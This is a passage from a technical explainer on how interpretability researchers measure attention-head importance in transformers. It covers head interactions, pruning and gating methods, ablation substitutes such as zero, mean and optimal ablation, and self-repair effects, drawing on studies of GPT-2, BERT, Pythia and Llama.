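Let $D(S)$ be the drop in performance when a researcher removes the set of heads $S$. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops:

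$$\operatorname{int}(S) = D(S) - \sum_{h \in S} D(\{h\})$$

For Xu's four heads, this is 0.692 − 0.366 = 0.326.

The interaction is positive when heads can replace each other and negative when they depend on each other. In the earlier toy example, two heads feed a third component. Suppose the model scores 1 if that component works and 0 if it doesn't. If either head is enough, removing one head doesn't change the score but removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 = +1. If the component needs both heads, removing either one lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 1 − 2 = −1.

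The choice of measure alone can also create an interaction. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 logits and each of four heads independently contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves the answer right, but removing all four makes it wrong, so the interaction is 1 in accuracy and zero in logit difference. Some of Xu's 0.326 could come from this effect, because Xu reports only accuracy for the retrieval task. On ordinary stories, the four separate removals raised the loss by a total of 0.068 nats and the joint removal raised it by 0.117, so the interaction was positive there too.

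Xu concludes that the full effect requires removing all four heads. However, Xu didn't test removing only three of them, so head 3, with its drop of 0.012, may contribute nothing. The drops for single heads also come from one model. Xu trained six copies from different random starting points, and the method picked out a different set of heads in each.

### Groups whose effects overlap

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) studies a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, including five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Wang identified the group from the weights alone, by measuring how well each head's write directions match the read directions of later heads.

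The test text is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Only copying can help the model predict the second block, so Wang measures the "induction gain", the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The intact model's induction gain is 12.40 nats. Wang removes heads by replacing their outputs with an average.

| Heads removed | Number | Share of the gain destroyed |
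|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| A head that attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% |
| The remaining heads of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads from the same layers destroyed 1.9% of the gain at the median and 4.9% at most.

The separate effects of the five induction heads and the other 25 sum to 133.7%, but the effect of the whole group is 94.7%, an interaction of −39.0 points. This would be expected if copying happens in two steps. Earlier heads record at each token which token came before it, and induction heads use that record to find the right place to copy from. Losing either step destroys much of the same gain.

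Splitting the same 30 heads into three parts, however, gives a positive interaction. The effects of the five induction heads, the previous-token head and the remaining 24 sum to 76.2%, which is 18.5 points less than the joint effect. The previous-token head and the 24 others destroy a total of 15.4% when Wang removes them separately and 72.9% when Wang removes them together, so they seem able to replace one another. Wang describes the difference between the summed and joint effects as a sign of redundancy. That fits the three-way split but not the two-way split, where dependence between the steps is the more natural explanation. The same group of heads can therefore show a positive or negative interaction, depending on how it is divided.

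Wang repeated the experiment on five other models, choosing a new group and new induction heads in each. In some models, some of the top five heads were outside the group, so the interaction in the table uses only the top heads inside the group. All numbers are percentages of the gain.

| Model | Top five induction heads | Those inside the group | Rest of the group | Whole group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
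| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 |

Deleting the five heads with the clearest induction pattern removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. In GPT-2 medium, it raised the loss on the repeated block only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the model could still copy almost perfectly without them. Other heads in the group may take over, and later layers may compensate.

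Some of the negative interactions are unavoidable, because when removing either of two groups destroys most of the gain, removing both can't destroy much more. (Values above 100% mean that the second block became harder to predict than the first.) The GPT-Neo result is also weak evidence, because removing random groups of the same size from outside the chosen group destroyed 63.5% of the gain in that model.

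Testing every combination of heads is impossible. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 17 million sets of four, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to remove.

### The gradient importance score

Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the loss is to each head's gate, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. Their score has a simple form in terms of the output weights.

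Take one example with loss $\mathcal{L}$, and multiply head $h$'s slice of W_O by a gate $\xi_h$. The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ of the slice becomes $\tilde{w}_{kj} = \xi_h (W_O)_{kj}$, whose derivative with respect to the gate is $(W_O)_{kj}$. By the chain rule, the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{k \in I_h} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{w}_{kj}} \frac{\partial \tilde{w}_{kj}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{k \in I_h} \sum_{j=1}^{d} (W_O)_{kj} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (W_O)_{kj}}$$

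So the slope is the sum of the slice's entries, each multiplied by its own gradient. This equals the earlier formula in terms of the head's output, because the gradient for the weight $(W_O)_{kj}$ is $\sum_t Z_{tk}\, \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial Y_{tj}$. Multiplying this gradient by the weight and summing over $k$ and $j$ gives $\sum_t (Z^h W_O^h)_t \cdot \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial Y_t$.

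In the two-head example, suppose the loss depends only on the layer's output at token 2, with gradient (0.2, −0.6). Head 1 has a weighted average of 1.5, so the gradients for its output weights (1, 1) are 1.5 × (0.2, −0.6) = (0.3, −0.9). Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results gives a slope of 1 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.9) = −0.6. The dot product of the vector head 1 writes and the output gradient gives the same slope, (1.5, 1.5) · (0.2, −0.6) = −0.6. Head 2 writes (3, −3), so its slope is (3, −3) · (0.2, −0.6) = 2.4.

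Removing a head moves its gate from 1 to 0, so a linear estimate of the change in loss is minus the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. Removing head 1 should raise the loss by about 0.6, and removing head 2 should lower it by about 2.4. The same linear approximation also gives a score for weights copied from another model.

Michel and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average over the data:

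$$s_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The score depends on taking the absolute value before averaging. A head with slopes of +2 on one text and −2 on another scores 2 this way, but would score 0 if the slopes were averaged first. A program that computes the weight gradients for a whole batch at once sums them over the examples, so it can't recover this score from them. The absolute value also discards the direction of the effect. In the example, head 2 would rank as the more important head even though the model is estimated to do better without it.

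The estimate for a group of heads is the sum of the separate estimates, so it always predicts an interaction of zero. For example, suppose two heads can replace each other and the loss is $(1-\xi_1)(1-\xi_2)$, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are their gates. When both gates are 1, the slope of the loss with respect to each gate is zero, yet setting both gates to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 1.

The procedure has four steps:

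1. Compute the scores on the training data or a sample of it.
2. Divide each score by the root of the sum of squares in its layer, so that layers are on a similar scale.
3. Sort all heads in the model by score.
4. Remove them in steps of 10%, lowest scores first, and test the model after each step without any retraining.

Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance fell noticeably. Further pruning caused a sharp drop. The gradient ranking gave better results than ranking heads by their single-head scores.

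A separate experiment shows how strongly layers interact. Michel and colleagues reduced one BERT layer at a time to its best single head. Accuracy changed by −0.96 to +0.10 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. If these effects were additive, reducing all 12 layers this way would remove 92% of the heads and lower accuracy by only about 3.3 points.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) kept only 10% of BERT's heads and measured accuracy on the same kind of task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Choosing the heads by the gradient score gave about 40% accuracy, which is close to guessing among the three possible answers. Choosing them by a score that attributes predictions to attention patterns gave about 60%, still a loss of far more than 3.3 points.

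The damage also depends on where the heads are. In the translation model, keeping only one head in the last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points from 36.05. Removing more than 60% of the heads from the encoder-decoder attention layers ruined translation, but removing 80% from the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention layers still left a BLEU score of about 30.

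### Learned gates with retraining

A ranking fixes the order of removal before any heads are removed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, 2019) instead trained the gates, so that whether one head was kept could depend on which others remained. Their main models translated English into Russian and had 48 encoder heads, 8 in each of 6 layers.

They wanted to penalise the number of open gates, which is called an L0 penalty. Training needs a smooth objective, but this count jumps from one whole number to the next. They therefore made each gate $g_i$ a random number from a distribution called Hard Concrete. It takes a smooth distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, and moves everything outside that range to exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a gate is 0 then changes smoothly with the distribution's parameters $\phi_i$, and training can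 minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's ordinary weights. The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them.

Voita and colleagues first trained a model normally, then added the gates and continued training with the penalty. In the main experiment, they froze the decoder's weights while training the encoder, so the decoder could not compensate for removed encoder heads. The gates ended up almost fully open or closed, so they could remove the closed heads from the final model.

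Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU on news-translation data, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles. A further experiment put gates on all 144 heads in the model, and the model scored within 0.25 BLEU of the original with 58 heads left.

The surviving heads tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word, linking a verb to its subject, or picking out rare words. With 17 encoder heads left, Voita and colleagues still found every role they had identified, and they conclude that specialised heads are the most important. As pruning continued, however, some heads took on new roles, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations.

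### Learned gates with frozen weights

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, also learn a gate for every head, but they keep all of the model's weights fixed. Their gates $G_{\ell h}$, for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1 that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

The first term is the loss on the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, which is large for gates near 1 and very negative for gates near 0. Nam and colleagues limit its size so that the first term dominates. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0.

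They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and once with a negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. If a head makes no difference to the task, its gate moves in the direction $\lambda$ pushes it in both fits, which distinguishes it from heads that help or harm.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
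| Facilitating: removal hurts the task | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: removal helps the task | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: removal has little effect | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, running it ten times for each model and task. On average, 52.6% of heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5 for mathematics, compared with 25.6% for syntax questions and 27.4% for common-sense questions. Most heads were irrelevant to the syntax and common-sense tasks.

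The results varied widely between runs. For syntax, only 0.7% to 1.5% of a model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs, but 68% to 73% were facilitating in at least one. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38% facilitating in every run and 74% to 81% in at least one. Nam and colleagues infer that a model contains several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

Two heads that can replace each other would produce this pattern. When the fitting favors closed gates, it can close the gate of either head but not both. The head whose gate stays open is labeled facilitating and the other irrelevant, and another run may reverse the labels. Noise in the fitting could also cause some of the variation. To check the labels, Nam and colleagues switched heads on and off in order of their scores. The probability of the right text fell for facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant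 ones and rose for interfering ones. All the other gates stayed at their $G^+$ values during this check, so it confirms what a head does in that configuration but not in others.

Researchers can also use the method to look for heads that serve one version of a task but not another. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B that preserved accuracy when the model had to work out a task from ten examples, but destroyed accuracy when the prompt described the task in words. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. For turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates fitted for the reverse effect removed the ability to learn from examples, but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities apparently share some heads,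 at least for this task.

### Regression on random groups

Bair and colleagues developed a faster alternative to a full sweep, regression on random groups of heads, which doesn't need gradients or trained gates. It uses compressed sensing, a general technique for recovering a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. The method therefore assumes that only a few heads matter much for a task.

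For a model with $N$ heads and $M$ test runs, the method works as follows:

1. Build a table $\Phi$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, where $\Phi_{ij} = 1$ if run $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The best version removes every head in about the same number of runs.
2. Zero the chosen heads in each run and record the model's accuracy $y_i$.
3. Find the head effects $x$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M} \lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

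4. Select the heads with the most negative effects.

The first term measures how well the head effects predict the accuracies, with $\beta_0$ as the baseline. The second penalises the sum of the effects' absolute values, which sets most of the effects to zero. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Bair and colleagues assume that the effects of the important heads approximately add up, and treat interactions as noise, but some of each interaction still enters the estimates. Suppose removing head 1 alone causes a drop of $D_1$, removing head 2 alone causes a drop of $D_2$, and their interaction is $J$. Each run removes each head independently with probability $p$. The drop from removing head 1 is then $D_1$ when head 2 is present and $D_1 + J$ when it is absent, so the average drop is $D_1 + pJ$. Two heads that fully replace each other would each score zero in a single-head sweep, but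 $pJ$ here, before the penalty shrinks it.

The table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B by how many percentage points performance falls after removing the five heads each method selects. The greedy search removes the head whose removal lowers performance most, tests each remaining head with that one still removed, and repeats until it has removed five.

| Task | Greedy search (5,120 runs) | One single-head sweep (1,024 runs) | Random groups |
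|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 runs) |

The greedy search did better than the single sweep on all four tasks. This would be expected if interactions between heads matter, because the greedy search takes earlier removals into account. Random groups came close to the greedy result for swearing but did worse than the single sweep for rhyming.

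Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing the top five mathematics heads lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 23 to 61 points on average, and scores on general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads caused most of the damage (35 points), and the others in the top five were less stable. The method's top five shared only a third of their members with the top five from the single sweep with 100 runs, and about half with 300.

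Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which, unlike theirs, estimates interactions between heads. On the mathematics problems, ProxySPEX used 500 runs, searched only three layers, and found heads whose removal lowered scores by 41.9 points. Their own method used 300 runs, searched the whole model, and found heads whose removal lowered scores by 41.1 points. Finding a damaging set apparently did not require modelling interactions in this case, although ProxySPEX normally uses many more runs. Finding such a set also falls short of explaining how the model does mathematics. In preliminary tests, a model that kept its task-specific heads but lost most of the others performed poorly, so the task-specific heads were necessary but not sufficient.

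### Random pruning and what prunability means

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) found in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* that removing heads at random often does little harm, although it should be risky if a few heads matter much more than others. They zeroed randomly chosen heads in translation models with 144 heads and in BERT, then trained the translation models for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data) and BERT for 10. Removing 75% of the translation models' heads lowered BLEU by 0.87 for English to Russian and by 0.46 for English to German. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average over four tasks.

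This may only seem to contradict Michel and colleagues, who could remove only 40% of BERT's heads even when they chose the least important ones. They didn't retrain the model, and retraining changes what such an experiment measures.

| Study | How it chose the heads | Retraining after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Variety of outputs during training | No |
| Wang | Links between weights | No |
| Michel and colleagues | Gradient score | No |
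| Nam and colleagues | Learned gates | No, only the gates changed |
| Bair and colleagues | Regression on random groups | No |
| Voita and colleagues | Learned gates | Yes, while the gates closed |
| Budhraja and colleagues | At random | Yes |

The drop in performance after removing heads measures how much the trained model relies on them or, if the model is then retrained, how well the remaining weights can learn to do without them. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) uses this distinction to explain why Michel and colleagues and Voita and colleagues reached different conclusions about the link between a head's importance and its having an interpretable role. It adds that the properties of heads after pruning may not hold for the original heads.

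Voita et al. and Budhraja et al. both retrained English–Russian models of the same size on 2.5 million sentence pairs, so their results are roughly comparable. Voita et al. also trained small models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models. The table shows the change in BLEU from each study's full model.

| Heads removed | Learned gates | Random pruning | Small model trained from scratch |
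|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | +0.02 | +0.29 | −0.13 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −0.87 | −1.04 |
| About 82% | −0.70 | −1.12 | −1.19 |

Random pruning did as well as learned gates until about 60% of heads were removed. Beyond that, learned gates lost only about three fifths as much performance as random pruning, so the choice of heads mattered. When the most heads were removed, random pruning did barely better than training a small model from scratch. These results suggest that heads can be pruned, with retraining, partly because the task needs few of them, whichever ones they are. The two studies used different baselines and training schedules, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

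Budhraja and colleagues also tested importance more directly by comparing models that kept more heads in the layers earlier work considered important with models that kept more heads in the other layers. With half the heads removed, the first kind scored 29.01 BLEU and the second 29.35. With 75% removed, they scored 28.48 and 28.35, so neither choice was consistently better. However, this tests the importance of layers, because the heads within each layer were still chosen at random. It doesn't show that removing the heads Voita and colleagues found to be specialised would do no more harm than removing others.

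Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, measured pruned models before and after retraining. They used gradient scores to choose which heads and feed-forward blocks to remove from BERT, and kept removing them as long as the model retained at least 90% of its performance. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they built random subnetworks of the same size, and "bad" ones made mainly from the discarded parts. To retrain a subnetwork, they reset its weights to their pretrained values and trained it on the task again.

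After retraining, random subnetworks mostly did as well as good ones. Even the bad ones recovered much of the lost performance, reaching 80% accuracy on the sentence-pair task, compared with 83.7% for Budhraja and colleagues' full BERT. The retrained bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over nine tasks, compared with 0.52 for randomly pruned models that started from random weights. The discarded parts must therefore have contained something useful from pretraining, even though they had the lowest gradient scores. But the bad subnetworks also included some parts of the good ones. On the sentence-pair task, the good subnetwork kept 55% of the weights, so nearly a fifth of the equally large bad one had to come from it.

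The good subnetworks also changed when Prasanna and colleagues repeated the training with a different random initialization of the final classifier. On one question-answering task, some heads survived in all five runs and others in only one or two. A single run therefore can't identify which heads in BERT are necessary for a task.

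## Why the measured drop can differ from what the head contributed

The experiments so far measure a head's contribution by how much performance drops after its removal. That drop can be too large, because the value a researcher puts in place of the head's output can itself harm performance. It can also be too small, because later parts of the network can make up for some of the loss.

### The loss as a function of the substitute value

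Removing a head always means putting some other value in its place, even if that value is zero. Let $\mathcal{L}(c)$ be the average loss over a set of texts when the constant vector $c$ replaces head $h$'s weighted average $Z^h$ at every position, and let $\mathcal{L}_0$ be the loss of the intact model. The measured drop is then

$$\Delta(c) = \mathcal{L}(c) - \mathcal{L}_0$$

The common methods differ in how they choose $c$:

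- Zero ablation sets $c = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $c$ to the average of $Z^h$ over some reference texts.
- Optimal ablation sets $c$ to $c^*$, the constant that gives the lowest loss.

For each test text, resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produced on another text, drawn at random. Its score is therefore an average of $\Delta(c)$ over many values of $c$, rather than the value for a single constant.

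Just as with a head's average output, a researcher can write any constant into the weights. With $c$ in place of $Z^h$, the layer's output at each position is

$$\sum_{g \neq h} Z^g W_O^g + c\,W_O^h + b_O$$

The term $c\,W_O^h$ is the same vector for every text and every position, like the output bias $b_O$. Setting the head's slice of $W_O$ to zero and changing the output bias to $b_O + c\,W_O^h$ therefore gives exactly the same layer output as replacing the head's value before $W_O$ with $c$. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all delete the same weights and differ only in the resulting output bias.

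In the two-head example with a causal mask, head 1's weighted average is 2 at token 1 and 1.5 at token 2, so its mean is 1.75. Mean ablation zeroes the head's output row, (1, 1), and adds (1.75, 1.75) to the output bias. The layer's output at token 2 changes from (4.5, −1.5) to (4.75, −1.25). Zero ablation changes it much more, to (3, −3).

This works only if the constant is the same at every position, and it can't reproduce resample ablation, which needs a new vector for each text.

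### How a substitute does damage of its own

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a substitute can worsen the model's performance. One is deletion, the loss of the information the head carried about the text. The other, which they call spoofing, is the insertion of false information. The substitute may make the model treat the text as a different text, or it may conflict with the other heads' outputs, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

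Suppose a classifier relies on one head alone to tell two equally common inputs apart, and gives the right label a probability of 99%. If replacing the head's output with a constant makes the classifier give each label 50%, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Resample ablation instead replaces the output with one from a random input, which is the wrong kind half the time. In those cases the right label gets a probability of 1% and the loss is 4.61 nats, so the average loss is about 2.3 nats. Both methods remove all the information the head's output carried about the input, but resampling gives a higher loss because it also makes the classifier confidently wrong half the time.

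Zero can be a misleading value too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place substitutes on a scale for models that judge statements true or false. If a unit has the value $a$ on a statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between $a$ and its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, then a substitute $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

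A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite statement, and 0 puts it at the neutral midpoint between the two. For example, if a unit is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the unit to zero then gives a dose of −2, which would push the model towards "false" twice as hard as a real false statement does.

Ahmad and colleagues measured these doses for single neurons in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose when zeroing a neuron or replacing its value with the average. The dose from zeroing varied from prompt to prompt. Using the average was roughly neutral overall, but it gave large doses on pairs of statements for which the neuron's two values were close together.

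Randomly zeroing components during training could make zero a harmless value, because later layers can learn to treat it as "no information". Li and Janson point out that this produces a different model and encourages it to spread each function over many components, which would make single heads harder to study.

### The best constant as a lower bound

Li and Janson argue that a head's importance should answer the question of how well the model could have done without it. This leads to optimal ablation, because its drop can't exceed that of any method whose substitute is independent of the text. The proof takes one step. Such a method draws $c$ from some distribution, so its expected loss is the average of $\mathcal{L}(c)$ over that distribution. An average can't be lower than the minimum:

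$$\mathbb{E}_c[\mathcal{L}(c)] \geq \mathcal{L}(c^*)$$

Subtracting $\mathcal{L}_0$ from both sides gives the result for the drops. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which the distribution has only one value. The proof needs the substitute to be independent of the text, because otherwise the substitute could carry information about the text and so do better than any constant.

No formula gives $c^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would be optimal if the rest of the model were linear in the head's output and the loss were squared error, but neither is true of a language model.

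Their main test uses GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They replaced each of its 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn with a constant fitted separately for each token position. They defined the loss as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The intact model's loss is therefore zero, and no substitute can appear to improve it. For comparison, they also took substitutes from versions of the prompts with other names.

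| Substitute | Average drop | Optimal drop as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with other names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

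For the median component, zeroing caused a drop about nine times the optimal one, resampling nearly six times, and replacing with the mean three times. The average drop was 17 times the optimal one for zeroing, 16 times for resampling and 12 times for the mean. The average depends mostly on the important components, so the excess is not limited to the many components that matter little for this task. These figures combine heads with feed-forward blocks, so the excess for heads alone may be different.

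The matched prompt changes only the names, so it is less likely to insert conflicting information. It gave the ranking closest to the optimal constant's. However, this method requires pairs of prompts that line up word for word, and Li and Janson note that many questions can't be studied this way. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position.

Another test kept only some of the 32,491 connections between GPT-2 small's components and replaced what passed along the rest. When 1,000 connections were kept, the best network under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best one under mean ablation and 88% lower loss than the best one under resampling. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest loss on a second task, completing sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

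Li and Janson also compared these networks with ones that earlier researchers had built by hand. Under the other methods, automatically chosen networks with fewer connections had 84% to 85% lower loss than the handmade network for the names task. Under optimal ablation, the best network of the same size had only 29% lower loss. The handmade network was apparently close to complete, and had looked poor mainly because of the values the other methods substituted for the parts it left out.

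Li and Janson attribute the whole excess over the optimal drop to spoofing, since every constant carries equally little information about the text. The proof supports only the narrower conclusion that the optimal drop is a lower bound on the drops from other text-independent substitutes. The optimal drop may be well below what the head contributed, because the search for a low loss may also find a constant that gets other components to take over the head's job. Li and Janson mention this possibility but think a model is unlikely to have many idle mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. However, Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small on the same sentences used here.

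### Tests of the substitute since 2025

In larger models, the choice between zero and the mean has sometimes made little difference. Bair and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B with zeros and, separately, with means. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with means, and accuracy on plain arithmetic fell by 60.2 and 55.4. These gaps between the two methods are smaller than the variation between test samples. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with either method. The damage is therefore not specific to zeros, but without a comparison to an optimal constant, the test can't rule out that both methods cause excess damage.

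*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that appear when models learn to reason, found a larger difference. In preliminary tests, mean ablation often separated the study's groups of heads only weakly, so the study used zeros instead. Zeroing removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Zeroing can therefore cause a large drop even if the head contributes nothing specific to the text. For this reason, the study treats its scores as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output, and it leaves optimal ablation to future work.

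A head's mean output also depends on the text used to compute it. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, use two means for the same heads. When they test learning from examples in the prompt, they insert the head's average output at the last token of prompts from 29 other tasks. When they test the prediction of ordinary text, they insert its average over natural text. Each mean suits its test, but the resulting scores are relative to different baselines.

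### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The final residual stream is a sum of vectors from all components, so the right token's logit, or raw score, is also a sum, once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed. Head $h$'s share of it is the head's direct effect,

$$\mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{(Z^h W_O^h)_t \cdot u}{S}$$

where $t$ is the last token, $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right token's logit, and $S$ is the number by which the normalisation divides. The total effect of a removal is the change in the logit that the model actually outputs, after all later components have responded.

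Components before the head don't change when a researcher removes it. The change in the logit therefore has three parts:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h + \sum_{\text{later } i} \Delta\mathrm{DE}_i + \text{change due to normalisation}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as everything except the first part:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

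If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result can also be negative. Some heads have a direct effect close to zero but supply information to later heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them still lowers that logit. This definition of self-repair therefore works best for late heads, whose effect on the output is mostly direct.

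Weight ablation can't separate the head's own contribution from later layers' responses to its removal, because every later layer recomputes its output from the changed residual stream. Measuring a later component's effect on the drop requires editing activations, such as by holding that component's output at its value from the intact run.

Wang and colleagues' backup heads were the first known case of self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a broader version in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and named it the Hydra effect. When they removed whole attention layers during factual recall, later layers compensated.

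Rushing and Nanda tested whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They resampled each head of Pythia 1B in turn over one million tokens of its training data, then did the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama 7B. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. In every model family, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

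The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia 410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicted how far the logit would fall. No fixed correction can therefore recover the direct effect from the measured drop.

### Repair by the final normalisation

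Some self-repair occurs even when no component comes after the head. In the Pythia models, the attention layer and the feed-forward block of each layer run side by side, so only the final normalisation follows a head in the last layer. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If removing the head changes this number from $S$ to $S'$, the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h)$$

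and the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale makes the measured drop about 38% smaller than the head's direct effect because it also scales the contributions of all the other components.

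Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream because components often write in similar directions, especially when several raise the same token's logit. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia 160M, again on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean replacement and 100% with zeroing. For another last-layer head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect had also been to raise it. The substitute value can thus change both the damage and the repair.

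Across models, normalisation repaired about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. To reduce the problem, they recommend either freezing the normalisation at its original scale or avoiding zero ablation.

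### Repair by later components

The measured drop can be smaller than the head's contribution because later components stop cancelling part of that contribution when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

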